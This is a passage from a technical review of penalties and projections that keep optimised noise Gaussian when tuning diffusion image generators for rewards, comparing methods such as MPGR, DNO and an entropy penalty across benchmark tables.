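Randomly shuffling a checkerboard of +1s and −1s leaves no more correlation between neighbours than in real noise. A uniformly random shuffle of any vector has the same distribution whatever order the entries started in. The average penalty over all shuffles therefore depends only on the vector's values, not on their arrangement. It shares this limitation with the kurtosis penalty.

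Shuffling the exact ±1 board typically removes its DNO penalty. If we cut the board into horizontal pairs in its original order, the two entries in each pair always have opposite signs, so M₂ = 1 and p₂ is about 2e^(−2706). After a random shuffle, the correlation is typically around 0.006, far below the 0.029 at which the penalty starts, and p₂ is 1. MPGR also gives the shuffled board a loss about as low as that of genuine noise, because the board has the right mean, the right mean square and an ordinary-looking spectrum.

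This fits Hwang and colleagues' own caveat that a low value of their loss doesn't guarantee that a vector is Gaussian, and that the value alone is an unreliable measure of how close the vector is to Gaussian.

Yet MPGR does remove checkerboards in practice, so something other than the average penalty must be responsible. The most likely cause is the fresh shuffle at each step, which changes the gradient slightly and so in effect adds a small random perturbation to the noise, while L₁ and L₂ keep the noise's mean and norm steady. After enough steps, these perturbations replace almost any pattern with new noise.

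Chang and colleagues found evidence for this when they ran the penalties at many learning rates. Their reimplementation of MPGR gave its best results at a rate of 0.1, where the vector was still changing too much to count as settled, and they concluded that it was relying on randomness in the optimiser. A vector could pass their test for having settled and still rely on this randomness, because the test allowed a mean squared change of 0.005 per step, and 200 independent changes of that size would add up to the variance of the noise.

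The published code for DNO may also test the original order as well as the shuffled ones. Tang and colleagues report a low probability for their vector made of a quarter-length segment repeated four times, and testing shuffled pairs alone would be unlikely to produce a probability that low.

The methods can still be useful under either explanation, because noise made random by perturbation is still random. But the outcome then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as the penalty.

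### Neighbouring pairs at three scales

The entropy method of Chang and colleagues keeps the noise vector's entries in their original order. It estimates one KL divergence from the individual values and another from pairs of adjacent values.

In either case, let P be the distribution of the collected values v, and G the standard Gaussian of the same dimension, with density g. The divergence splits into two parts:

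KL(P‖G) = (average of −log g(v)) − (entropy of P).

The first part equals the average of ‖v‖²/2 plus a constant, and minimising it alone would shrink all the values to zero. Subtracting the entropy counteracts this, because entropy is higher when the values are more spread out. The difference is smallest when the values follow the bell curve.

Because an ordinary histogram has no useful gradient, Chang and colleagues smooth it by placing a small bell curve on each value and adding the curves. Comparing every pair of values would take time proportional to the square of the number of values, so they compare each value with 128 fixed bins instead.

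They then have to combine the two divergences into an estimate for the whole vector. Adding up all the pairs would count most pixels four times, since a pixel inside the grid has four neighbours. The Bethe correction, which comes from statistical physics, subtracts the surplus. It is easiest to see for three pixels in a row, A, B and C, where A affects C only through B. Their joint probability is

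p(A, B, C) = p(A, B) · p(B, C) / p(B),

and dividing by p(B) is necessary because B appears in both pairs. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, so the divergence of the row is the sum for the two pairs minus the one for B. On a grid the rule becomes

KL ≈ Σ KL(pairs) + Σ (1 − d) · KL(pixels),

where d is the number of neighbours of each pixel. Inside the grid, this subtracts three of the four counts.

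The rule is exact if the connections between pixels form no loops, but a grid has many. Chang and colleagues measured the error on smoothly correlated Gaussian fields, for which they could calculate the true divergence. Estimates from single pixels alone were 22–27% too low, and estimates from uncorrected pairs were more than 200% too high. With the correction, the error was 2.6–5.0%.

The Bethe formula is less accurate for rigid patterns. For Gaussian noise with checkerboard signs, it gives twice the true divergence, which is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats per pixel. It would still work as a penalty, which only needs to be zero for genuine noise and clearly positive for the pattern.

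Adjacent pairs give little information about pixels that are far apart. The method therefore also shrinks the noise by averaging each 2 × 2 block, and repeats the calculation on the smaller grid. The average of four independent standard Gaussians has a standard deviation of ½, so doubling it restores the original distribution. Chang and colleagues use three scales with weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25. At the coarsest scale, each pixel represents a 4 × 4 block, so two neighbouring pixels span eight original pixels. The penalty constrains longer-range structure only indirectly.

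### Starting from a checkerboard

Hwang and colleagues tested the penalties without any reward. They started from a checkerboard, minimised each penalty in turn, and gave the result to FLUX with the prompt "A guitar". The norm, KL and kurtosis penalties improved the histogram but left a strong checkerboard after 10,000 iterations, as expected from the ranking argument. DNO, run from its official code with k = 4, improved both the histogram and the spectrum, but the noise still had some visible structure and the picture had unnatural textures. MPGR produced noise with no visible pattern and a clean guitar, in about a fiftieth of DNO's time.

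Chang and colleagues used a checkerboard to test which parts of their method were necessary. The checkerboard's squares were several pixels wide, so averaging blocks and doubling the result makes the pattern stronger at coarser scales. The table shows how far the individual values diverged from a Gaussian after optimisation. No penalty included the 1/8 scale, so it serves as an independent check.

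| Terms in the penalty | Full scale | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the checkerboard itself) | 1.634 | 2.898 | 8.647 | 32.386 |
| Single values | 0.001 | 0.561 | 3.866 | 17.095 |
| Single values, three scales | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.463 |
| Adding pairs | 0.001 | 0.146 | 1.906 | 9.045 |
| Adding pairs, three scales | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.186 |
| Adding pairs and the Bethe correction | 0.002 | 0.090 | 1.223 | 6.674 |
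| Adding pairs and the Bethe correction, three scales | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.040 |
| Random noise, for comparison | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.026 |

Using several scales made by far the largest difference. Even a penalty that uses only single values works well at three scales, because the variance of a block average depends on the correlations inside the block. The Bethe correction helped less, mainly at the 1/8 scale, where the complete method reached 0.040, close to the 0.026 of random noise.

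At the scales the penalty includes, the optimised noise is closer to a perfect Gaussian than random noise is. At quarter scale, for example, its divergence is 0.005, compared with 0.015 for random noise. A random draw has sampling error, and a penalty that is lowest at zero divergence removes some of that error along with the pattern. A lower score therefore doesn't always mean more typical noise, though it is unclear whether removing the sampling error harms the images.

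### Starting from a half-noisy cake

Noise optimisation starts with ordinary noise and the reward gradient adds structure to it, so a pure checkerboard is an unrealistic test. Chang and colleagues made a more realistic one by mixing the latent of a cake photograph (the compressed form in which the generator handles images) with 50% noise. They minimised each penalty for 5,000 steps, tuning the learning rate separately for each, and then asked the generator for a photo of a house. The comparison leaves out DNO but includes two image-editing methods, Pix2Pix-Zero and ReNoise, whose penalties combine a correlation term with a KL term. The divergences in the table again refer to single values, and the times are for one evaluation of the penalty with its gradient step.

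| Penalty | Full scale | 1/2 | 1/4 | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the half-noisy cake) | 0.020 | 0.173 | 1.288 | – |
| Norm | 0.339 | 0.206 | 1.329 | 0.46 ms |
| KL | 0.013 | 0.183 | 1.334 | 0.41 ms |
| Pix2Pix-Zero | 0.024 | 0.072 | 0.096 | 2.64 ms |
| ReNoise | 0.670 | 0.049 | 0.697 | 3.09 ms |
| MPGR | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.71 ms |
| Entropy | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 15.02 ms |
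| Random noise, for comparison | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.015 | – |

At full scale, the histogram of the half-noisy cake image already nearly matches that of typical noise. The cake shows up at quarter scale because averaging removes much of the noise and leaves the broad shapes. MPGR and the entropy method removed those shapes, but the norm and KL penalties had no effect on them.

The entropy method has the lowest numbers, as expected, because the table measures roughly what that method minimises. MPGR is already about as close to a Gaussian as random noise is, so the remaining difference between the two methods has little meaning by this measure. Chang and colleagues also had to write their own version of MPGR from its published description.

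Their wider comparison is fairer to the other methods because it uses separate measures, such as spectral flatness and the independence of the latent's channels. They started from checkerboards, image latents, generated latents and reward gradients, each mixed with different amounts of noise. Among runs in which the vector settled, the entropy method matched genuine noise best, and it worked over a wider range of learning rates than MPGR. It did well on image latents and reward gradients but less well on checkerboards, and it generally needed a starting vector with at least 25% noise.

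The method can fail without that noise. When Chang and colleagues started from the clean latent of a bat photograph, large structures survived the optimisation, and the generator produced a visibly degraded house from the result. They attribute this to the method's reliance on neighbouring pairs, which is a local approximation even at three scales. They add that noise optimisation rarely starts so far from Gaussian noise. This makes the failure less of a concern for short runs, but a long run with a strong reward could gradually build up large structures.

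### Running time and weights

The entropy penalty takes about 33 times as long per step as the norm penalty and 21 times as long as MPGR. Its time per step increases with the size of the latent. Chang and colleagues measured 6.0 ms on a 64 × 64 grid, 15.1 ms at 512 × 512 and 79.5 ms at 1024 × 1024, where the penalty also needed 889 MB of memory.

All these penalties, however, take little time to compute compared with running the generator. Hwang and colleagues needed about two minutes per 100 iterations on FLUX, or 1.2 seconds each, so a penalty that takes 15 ms would add a little over 1%. For most image generators, then, speed isn't a strong reason to prefer a weaker penalty.

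Choosing the weight λ is harder, because a penalty only discourages atypical noise. With the norm penalty, moving a distance δ off the shell lowers the objective by about λδ², so if the reward rises faster than that, the best solution lies off the shell. In DNO, Tang and colleagues found that a larger weight slowed the rise in reward, while a smaller one allowed more reward hacking. They used a weight of 1 for brightness and 0.1 for learned rewards, and advise tuning the weight on a few samples for each new reward.

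Weights don't carry over from one penalty to another either. To give all the penalties gradients of equal average size, Chang and colleagues had to weight the KL penalty 4,700 times as heavily as the norm penalty, the entropy penalty 460 times and MPGR 125 times. Hwang and colleagues rescale the penalty's gradient at each step to match the reward's in size, then double it.

Many methods don't rely on the penalty alone. Eyring and colleagues also clip the gradient and stop after at most 50 steps. Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025), in *CARINOX*, clip each reward's gradient separately so that none dominates the update. *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026) avoids the penalty weight by projecting the reward gradient onto a set of noise-like vectors before each update.

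## How well do the penalties work for image generators?

A checkerboard test measures whether a penalty restores typical noise. It involves no reward, so it can't show whether the penalty prevents reward hacking. To test this, researchers optimise the noise for one reward, with and without a penalty, and then judge the images by something other than that reward.

### Rewards that contradict the prompt

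Tang and colleagues tested DNO's penalty on a larger version of their black-duck demonstration. They prompted Stable Diffusion v1.5 for a black animal and rewarded brightness, or prompted it for a white animal and rewarded darkness. They picked the animals at random from a list and averaged over 1,000 random seeds. They measured how well the images still matched their prompts with the CLIP score, which comes from a network trained to pair images with captions, and with a similar score from a language model that accepts images.

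With the penalty, the reward rose slightly more slowly and the images matched their prompts much better throughout. Slowing the search might reduce the harm by itself, so Tang and colleagues also compared images that had reached almost the same reward. They show two such pairs, one of a black rabbit and one of a white chicken. Without the penalty, the animal was more likely to have the wrong colour. With it, DNO could get the same average brightness by turning the background pure white or pure black, which Stable Diffusion normally needs fine-tuning to do. Two hand-picked pairs are weak evidence, but comparing images at equal reward is the right approach.

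The penalty made less difference with learned rewards, under which the noise drifts less even without it. Tang and colleagues optimised the Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 and PickScore one at a time, using the other two as held-out rewards. When they optimised the Aesthetic Score, the penalty did not significantly affect speed, and it stopped the two held-out scores from falling.

DNO can also still raise the reward substantially with the penalty. In the longest runs, it raised the Aesthetic Score from 5.37 to 8.59, close to the 8.94 that AlignProp reached by fine-tuning the generator. It raised PickScore from 21.11 to 25.13, compared with 22.09 for ten minutes of best-of-n. But in each case DNO was optimising the score reported, so these gains are not evidence that the images improved.

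### Four rewards and fifty steps

ReNO, from 2024, is the baseline that most later researchers try to beat. Eyring and colleagues use one-step generators and optimise a weighted sum of four rewards (HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and the CLIP score). An image that exploits a flaw in one reward model may not score well with the others. The search runs for at most 50 steps and returns the highest-scoring image it found.

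ReNO's norm penalty has a weight of only 0.01. A noise vector whose norm is 3 away from the shell, further than almost any random draw, incurs a penalty of about 0.09. ImageReward alone ranges from about −2 to 2 on most images, so a small gain in reward can outweigh the penalty.

Eyring and colleagues tested ReNO on two benchmarks of prompts that specify several objects and their properties. The table gives the colour score from T2I-CompBench, which measures whether each object has the colour given in the prompt, and the average score from GenEval, which also covers counting and position.

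| Generator | Colour, before | Colour, with ReNO | GenEval, before | GenEval, with ReNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| PixArt-α DMD | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HyperSDXL | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| FLUX-schnell | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The colour scores may overstate the improvement. T2I-CompBench computes them by asking BLIP, a vision-language network, questions about the image, and ImageReward is also built on BLIP. When Eyring and colleagues optimised SD-Turbo for ImageReward alone, the colour score rose to 0.77, almost as high as with all four rewards. With each of the other three rewards alone, it rose only to 0.63–0.66. ImageReward may be better at judging colours, but some of its lead could come from errors that the two BLIP-based models share. Shared errors are less likely to explain the gains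 on GenEval, which uses an object detector unrelated to the rewards.

People also preferred the optimised images. Eyring and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of images for about 1,000 prompts, with hundreds of participants in each comparison. SD-Turbo with ReNO beat plain SD-Turbo 77% of the time. HyperSDXL with ReNO beat plain HyperSDXL more than 60% of the time and Stable Diffusion 3, a much larger commercial model, 54% of the time. Eyring and colleagues warn that crowdworker studies can be noisy, but a 77% win rate is too large to dismiss as noise.

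Every ReNO run used the norm penalty, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty rather than from combining rewards or stopping early. One side result suggests that the noise didn't stay typical. Images made from different seeds for the same prompt became more varied, and their average similarity on SD-Turbo fell from 0.77 to 0.71. Eyring and colleagues hypothesise that ReNO adds structure to the noise and moves it away from its usual mean of zero. If they are right, noise can become somewhat atypical in a short run and still produce images that people like better.

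### Five starting points

Kasaei and colleagues kept the norm penalty at the same weight in CARINOX (2025) and changed the rest of the search. They had noticed that gradient ascent often fails because of where it starts. If the prompt mentions a mouse and the first image lacks one, 50 steps may not add it. CARINOX therefore draws five noise vectors, optimises each for 50 steps, and keeps the image with the highest reward.

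It also uses a different mix of rewards. Kasaei and colleagues compared twelve automatic scores with human ratings in each category of T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of the benchmark, and counted how often each score ranked among the best three. They kept HPS, ImageReward, DA Score and VQA Score, the last two of which use questions about an image to check it. The plain CLIP score never ranked among the best. The mix is the same for every prompt, with equal weights, although the method's name includes "category-aware".

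Human raters then scored images for 200 prompts on how well they matched the text, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Method | SD-Turbo | SDXL-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| ReNO | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| CARINOX with one start | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| CARINOX with five starts | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The new rewards and the extra starts both seem to help. But the comparison with ReNO is uneven, because ReNO got only one start, and five starts take five times as many gradient steps. Kasaei and colleagues also chose their rewards using human ratings from the benchmark that supplied the test prompts, which may inflate the results. The gains do carry over to a second benchmark, HRS, where SD-Turbo's average score rose from 0.28 to 0.46, compared with 0.35 for ReNO.

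Much of the improvement comes from the gradient steps, not just from having more images to choose from. On the automatic T2I-CompBench++ scores, SD-Turbo averaged 0.39 unaided, 0.47 when Kasaei and colleagues only selected among random samples, 0.55 with optimisation from one start, and 0.57 with both. Scores stopped improving after about 50 steps, and in some categories they then fell slightly. This fall would be expected if the later steps mainly exploited flaws in the rewards.

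ReNO and CARINOX use the same penalty, so comparing them doesn't show how well it works. But both studies show that noise optimisation can produce images people prefer, at least over short runs with several rewards.

### Long runs on FLUX

Hwang and colleagues varied only the penalty. They optimised a one-step version of FLUX with a single reward for 500 steps, ten times as many as ReNO uses. They compared MPGR, DNO's penalty, the norm, KL and kurtosis penalties, and no penalty.

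In one experiment, Hwang and colleagues used the Aesthetic Score as the reward on a set of animal prompts and measured two held-out rewards, HPSv2 and ImageReward, every 100 steps. Without a penalty, the Aesthetic Score rose while both held-out rewards fell steadily, and the pictures became cartoonish. MPGR did best on all three scores and was ahead of both the norm penalty and DNO's penalty at every checkpoint.

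Surprisingly, MPGR also beat the unpenalised search on the Aesthetic Score, which the unpenalised search was set up to maximise. A penalty can't raise the highest reward available, since the unpenalised search can use every noise vector that the penalised one can. The unpenalised search must therefore have found high rewards more slowly or got stuck. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to gradients being more stable near typical noise.

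In the other experiment, Hwang and colleagues optimised PickScore on 60 prompts from T2I-CompBench++. The score soon levelled off without a penalty and with the norm, KL and kurtosis penalties, while MPGR reached higher scores in fewer steps. They call this a special case because PickScore measures image quality as well as the match to the prompt, so changes that raise the reward mostly lower the penalty too.

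### Penalties compared on SDXL-Turbo

Chang and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison, which includes their own entropy penalty. They prompted SDXL-Turbo with "A photo of a/an [animal]" for 45 different animals, generated four images of each, and optimised the noise for the Aesthetic Score over 200 steps. The other four columns show held-out rewards.

| Penalty | Aesthetic Score | CLIP score | HPSv2 | ImageReward | PickScore |
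|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 5.44 | 25.00 | 0.292 | 0.82 | 22.54 |
| None | 7.98 | 19.68 | 0.209 | −0.95 | 18.60 |
| KL | 6.59 | 22.24 | 0.255 | 0.27 | 19.94 |
| Norm | 6.63 | 21.80 | 0.250 | 0.19 | 19.81 |
| Pix2Pix-Zero | 7.03 | 20.97 | 0.244 | 0.07 | 19.45 |
| ReNoise | 5.81 | 23.29 | 0.257 | 0.25 | 20.39 |
| MPGR | 5.86 | 25.02 | 0.277 | 0.73 | 21.38 |
| Entropy | 6.48 | 24.57 | 0.288 | 0.83 | 21.63 |

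Without a penalty, the Aesthetic Score rose by more than 2.5 points while every held-out reward fell sharply, a clear case of reward hacking.

The most informative comparison is between the norm and entropy penalties, because they ended with similar Aesthetic Scores, 6.63 and 6.48. ImageReward fell from 0.82 to 0.19 with the norm penalty but didn't fall with the entropy penalty, and the other three held-out rewards were also much higher with the entropy penalty. The 0.15 difference in Aesthetic Score is probably too small to explain this, so the entropy penalty seems to make the same reward less damaging.

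Even so, the held-out rewards give no evidence that optimisation with the entropy penalty made the images better. The Aesthetic Score rose by a point, but ImageReward was unchanged to about two decimal places, and the other three held-out rewards fell slightly, PickScore by almost a point.

The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Chang and colleagues shortened it to "A/An [animal]", optimising the noise with MPGR lowered the Aesthetic Score from 5.99 to 5.74 on SDXL-Turbo and from 6.12 to 5.87 on SD-Turbo. With the entropy penalty on SD-Turbo, the score rose by only 0.09 and ImageReward fell from 0.35 to −0.33, so it would have been better to leave the noise unoptimised on that generator with those settings.

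These numbers are hard to reconcile with Hwang and colleagues' experiment, in which MPGR reached the highest Aesthetic Score of any method. The two teams used different generators, learning rates, clipping limits and penalty weights, and Chang and colleagues ran their own reimplementation of MPGR. Any of these differences could explain the discrepancy, so a ranking of penalties from one such experiment may not hold in another.

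### Darkening white animals

Chang and colleagues also repeated the darkness test with 12 prompts of the form "A photo of a white [animal]" and four images for each. A lower brightness means a higher reward. The results for SDXL-Turbo were:

| Penalty | Brightness | CLIP score | HPSv2 | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 0.504 | 28.04 | 0.306 | 1.18 | 23.20 |
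| None | 0.021 | 18.61 | 0.110 | −2.28 | 17.57 |
| KL | 0.005 | 19.36 | 0.101 | −2.23 | 18.10 |
| Norm | 0.008 | 20.37 | 0.110 | −2.12 | 18.20 |
| Pix2Pix-Zero | 0.070 | 23.04 | 0.178 | −1.58 | 19.02 |
| ReNoise | 0.108 | 27.08 | 0.240 | −0.10 | 20.79 |
| MPGR | 0.228 | 28.17 | 0.287 | 0.93 | 22.47 |
| Entropy | 0.270 | 27.91 | 0.298 | 1.04 | 22.82 |

The norm and KL penalties barely helped here. Images optimised with them were almost completely black, even darker than those optimised with no penalty, and their held-out rewards were about as bad. Neither penalty detects patterns, so the optimiser could still use whichever pattern produced a black image.

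MPGR and the entropy penalty kept the held-out rewards close to their original values while roughly halving the brightness. But in this table, methods that darkened the images less almost always scored higher on ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore. The entropy penalty scored higher than MPGR on all three and also produced brighter images.

SD-Turbo gives a more extreme example. The task was to make the picture darker, but with the entropy penalty, brightness fell only from 0.499 to 0.481, while ImageReward rose slightly, from 1.08 to 1.13. This is the best result of any penalty when judged by held-out rewards alone, even though the picture barely darkened.

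DNO's penalty is missing from both tables, although Tang and colleagues designed this kind of test for it. Hwang and colleagues tested DNO's penalty but not the entropy penalty, so none of these experiments compares the two. It would be risky to infer the outcome by combining results from different generators.

### What held-out rewards can miss

Most of this evidence comes from held-out rewards, which are neural networks trained on human preferences, much like the reward being optimised. If two networks share a flaw, an image that exploits it will raise both scores.

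The reward models certainly overlap to some extent. According to Eyring and colleagues, HPSv2, PickScore and their version of the CLIP score all use the ViT-H/14 architecture, and the Aesthetic Score is a small network that takes CLIP features as input. ImageReward is based on BLIP, so it is a more independent check than the others.

Eyring and colleagues measured how well improvements carry over to a reward that was not optimised. They left out one of four rewards at a time, optimised the other three, and checked the one left out. On SD-Turbo, the left-out reward improved for 90% of images when it was ImageReward, 95% when it was HPSv2, 91% when it was PickScore and 80% when it was the CLIP score. The ImageReward result is the most convincing because the three optimised rewards were all CLIP-based and ImageReward is not. The HPSv2 result is weaker evidence because HPSv2 is CLIP-based, and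 so are PickScore and the CLIP score, which were still being optimised.

A held-out reward can also miss damage because it measures image quality poorly. The tests by Hong and colleagues described earlier showed how often HPS-family scores and ImageReward fail to reflect visible defects, so an optimised image could acquire a mangled paw or a strange texture with little effect on either score. If the image is unlike anything in the held-out model's training data, that model's score is also an extrapolation.

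A large fall in several held-out rewards is therefore stronger evidence than the absence of a fall. When ImageReward drops from 0.82 to −0.95 and three other scores also drop, something has almost certainly gone wrong, but the images may still have faults that ImageReward doesn't measure when it stays at 0.83.

The choice of the Aesthetic Score as the target also matters, because it ignores the prompt and the held-out rewards don't. Part of the fall in the held-out rewards may therefore come from images drifting off the subject, with no loss of visual quality. Eyring and colleagues briefly tried optimising the Aesthetic Score and found that the score rose but the images didn't always look better. They suspected that it was easier to hack because it ignores the prompt. That makes it a good stress test for a penalty, but a poor guide to how much a penalty would help with the mixed rewards that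 ReNO and CARINOX use.

Human ratings would settle many of these doubts. ReNO and CARINOX report human ratings, but only for whole methods, not for individual penalties. The comparisons between penalties rely on automatic scores and selected example images.

The prompts are another limitation. "A photo of a dog" has one object and no required colour, number or position, so an optimiser can get very little wrong. Chang and colleagues' brightness table uses 48 images per method, and neither of their tables has error bars, so a difference in ImageReward such as 0.93 versus 1.04 could easily be due to chance.

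### Less hacking or less optimisation?

A penalty can improve a held-out reward in two ways. It can steer the search towards images that get the same reward without exploiting the reward model, or it can just slow the search down. Taking fewer steps gives the second benefit without a penalty.

Chang and colleagues' aesthetic results allow a rough check. Suppose that, without a penalty, ImageReward fell in a straight line as the Aesthetic Score rose, from 0.82 at a score of 5.44 to −0.95 at 7.98. Stopping that search early, at the score each penalty reached, would then have given the following:

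| Penalty | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward if unpenalised (straight line) | ImageReward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 6.63 | −0.01 | 0.19 |
| KL | 6.59 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| ReNoise | 5.81 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| MPGR | 5.86 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Entropy | 6.48 | 0.10 | 0.83 |

By this estimate, the entropy penalty did far more than slow the search. The norm and KL penalties gained only about 0.2, and ReNoise did worse than early stopping would have. On SD-Turbo, the norm penalty gained almost nothing. The straight line gives −0.35 at the Aesthetic Score reached with that penalty, and the actual value was −0.33.

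The real path is probably curved, which likely makes the penalties look better than they are. Quality often holds steady or improves before it falls. If that happened here, stopping early would have preserved more of the ImageReward score than the straight line suggests. The small advantages of the norm penalty, the KL penalty and MPGR could then disappear, but the entropy penalty's advantage of 0.73 would be harder to erase.

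Comparisons between penalties also depend on their weights. Changing a penalty's weight trades reward against hacking, so each penalty has a curve of possible results. Chang and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues both balanced the gradients and then gave every penalty the same weight. This is even-handed, but it tests each penalty at only one weight, and a penalty that looks too weak might do well at ten times that weight. Tuning each penalty separately could be just as misleading if a team put more effort into tuning its own method.

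### Comparing penalties at the same reward

A fair test would compare images that have reached the same reward. This would mean running each penalty with a range of weights and learning rates, recording the whole search, and plotting quality against reward. The better penalty would give higher quality at the same reward. Hwang and colleagues' plots come closest to this because they show both kinds of score over 500 steps, but they cover only one weight per penalty.

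The test should start every method from the same noise vectors, choose each method's settings on one set of prompts, and report results on another set that includes several objects, colours and counts. Raters who don't know which method made each image should score how well it matches the prompt separately from its visible defects. The comparison must also include the unpenalised search, stopped as soon as it reaches the target reward, because a penalty adds a setting to choose and is only worth using if it beats early stopping.

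The comparison should also include best-of-n. One could draw ordinary samples from the generator until enough of them reached, say, an Aesthetic Score of 6.5, and compare them with optimised images that had the same score. The compute needed is manageable at moderate rewards, especially with one-step generators. Tang and colleagues' ten-minute runs reached that level even with the much slower Stable Diffusion v1.5.

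Some of the ordinary samples would score highly because of the reward model's usual shortcuts, but all of them would come from sampled Gaussian noise. If the optimised images were worse at the same score, the difference would measure the damage caused by moving away from typical noise, which is the only damage a Gaussianity penalty is designed to prevent.

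## Can the constraint be built into the optimisation step?

A penalty only discourages atypical noise, and its weight needs tuning. A hard constraint would avoid both problems by projecting the vector after each step, which means replacing it with the nearest vector that passes the tests.

The simplest projection rescales the vector to the right norm, but a checkerboard already has that norm, so the projection leaves it unchanged. Requiring MPGR's spectral penalty to be exactly zero would rule out the checkerboard, but nobody has a formula for the nearest vector that meets this requirement, and finding it numerically takes hundreds of gradient steps.

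### Projecting the gradient

*Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (Jisung Hwang and Minhyuk Sung, ICML 2026) changes MPGR's spectral test so that it has an exact, fast projection. The method applies this projection to the reward gradient before each update.

It starts with a Fourier transform of the gradient, scaled so that genuine noise would have an average squared magnitude of 1 at every frequency. The transform turns D real numbers into D complex ones, so half of the information is redundant. The coefficient at frequency D − k is the complex conjugate of the one at k, and changing only one of them would give a vector that isn't real. Hwang and Sung therefore keep one coefficient from each pair. The coefficients at frequencies 0 and D/2 have no partner and are both real, so they combine them into one complex number:

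y₀ = (ĝ₀ + i·ĝ_(D/2)) / √2.

This leaves D/2 complex numbers, or 32,768 for FLUX. In genuine noise they are independent, so the projection can change each one without affecting the others.

The method then cuts the list into 2,048 blocks of 16 neighbouring frequencies. Every block must satisfy two conditions:

Σ|y_j| = 16 · √π/2 ≈ 14.18

Σ|y_j|² = 16.

The sum of the magnitudes is the ℓ₁ norm, and the sum of their squares is the squared ℓ₂ norm. The target for each sum is its average for genuine noise. Together, the two targets fix the mean and spread of the magnitudes in each block and prevent any single magnitude from exceeding 2.68. A checkerboard is far from meeting them because all its energy is at one frequency.

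To find the nearest vector that meets the conditions, the projection keeps the phase of each coefficient, which determines where the peaks of that wave fall, and changes only its magnitude:

|y_j| → c · max(|y_j| − λ, 0).

λ controls how unequal the 16 magnitudes are, and c sets their overall size. When one frequency dominates the block, a negative λ raises all the others. A positive λ increases the relative differences between magnitudes that are too similar. Sorting the 16 magnitudes reduces the search for λ to a quadratic equation. An inverse Fourier transform then converts the result to an ordinary vector. On FLUX, the whole projection takes 0.04% of the running time.

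The projected gradient finally goes to Adam, a standard optimiser that averages recent gradients and adjusts the step size separately for each entry. The method has no penalty term and so no weight to tune, but the block size still has to be chosen.

### What a noise-like update guarantees

The projection discards the size of the gradient because the block conditions fix the size of the result. It also gives every block of frequencies the same energy, however little the block had before. But it keeps the phases the same, so the projected gradient never points downhill, and a small enough step along it should still raise the reward. Adam weakens both properties because it rescales each entry after the projection, so the final step may not satisfy the block conditions.

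The larger gap is that these conditions apply to the update and not to the noise vector, so a series of noise-like updates can still build up a pattern. For example, if a vector satisfies the conditions, reversing the sign of every coefficient except one gives a second vector that also satisfies them, because they depend only on magnitudes. The sum of the two vectors is a single pure wave. Repeated updates can also make the noise vector too long, since adding two independent FLUX noise vectors gives a norm of about 362 instead of 256.

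Hwang and Sung present it as an advantage that the noise vector need not satisfy the conditions. In their main experiments, however, they also project the noise vector itself after every update, which guarantees the right norm and prevents any single frequency from dominating.

The block conditions still don't guarantee typical noise. If every coefficient had a phase of zero, all the waves would peak in the same place. The vector could satisfy every block condition, but one of its entries would be about 227, while the largest entry in a genuine draw is a little over 4. A search that starts from random phases is unlikely to end up there, but the block conditions don't control the histogram of the entries, which stays typical only if the phases stay sufficiently random.

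### Faster ascent on FLUX

Hwang and Sung optimised the Aesthetic Score for 200 steps on a fast version of FLUX, with the animal prompts used to test MPGR. The table gives PickScore multiplied by 100 to match the earlier scale.

| Method | Aesthetic Score | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 5.99 | 21.92 | 0.296 | 0.83 |
| No penalty | 7.01 | 21.29 | 0.268 | 0.41 |
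| DNO's penalty | 7.02 | 21.83 | 0.286 | 0.70 |
| MPGR | 7.13 | 21.95 | 0.292 | 0.75 |
| Projecting the gradient | 8.65 | 21.76 | 0.289 | 0.77 |
| Projecting the gradient and the noise | 8.91 | 22.03 | 0.299 | 0.85 |

Projecting the gradient produced most of the gain in the Aesthetic Score, but with that alone, all three held-out rewards ended below their starting values. Projecting the noise as well brought all three slightly above their starting values, so the guarantee on the noise vector seems to matter.

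The method also reached an Aesthetic Score of 7.12 after 60 steps. This took 69.7 seconds, about 30% of the 235.5 seconds MPGR needed to reach 7.13. PickScore, the only held-out score reported for this comparison, was about 22.0 for both methods at that point, so it shows no difference in quality at nearly equal reward. The method's advantage is that it searches faster and can go further before the held-out rewards fall.

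As in the earlier tests of MPGR, the constrained search scored higher than the unpenalised one on the reward that both were maximising. This may be because spreading each step over all frequencies lets the search make progress in directions where the raw gradient is weak.

The learning rate may also matter. Hwang and Sung tested the penalties at their own method's learning rate and at half that rate, but not at higher rates.

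A badly chosen penalty weight doesn't explain the difference. Across weights from 0.5 to 4, the best Aesthetic Score for any penalty was 7.23, with ReNO's norm penalty. Drawing more samples doesn't close the gap either, since best-of-200 reached only 6.65.

The method also reached the highest target score when the reward was PickScore, HPSv2 or ImageReward. The largest test used PickScore as the reward and 1,000 prompts. The method raised PickScore from 22.70 to 26.60, compared with 24.38 for MPGR. The held-out HPSv2 rose from 0.286 to 0.315, but the held-out Aesthetic Score fell slightly, from 5.71 to 5.62.

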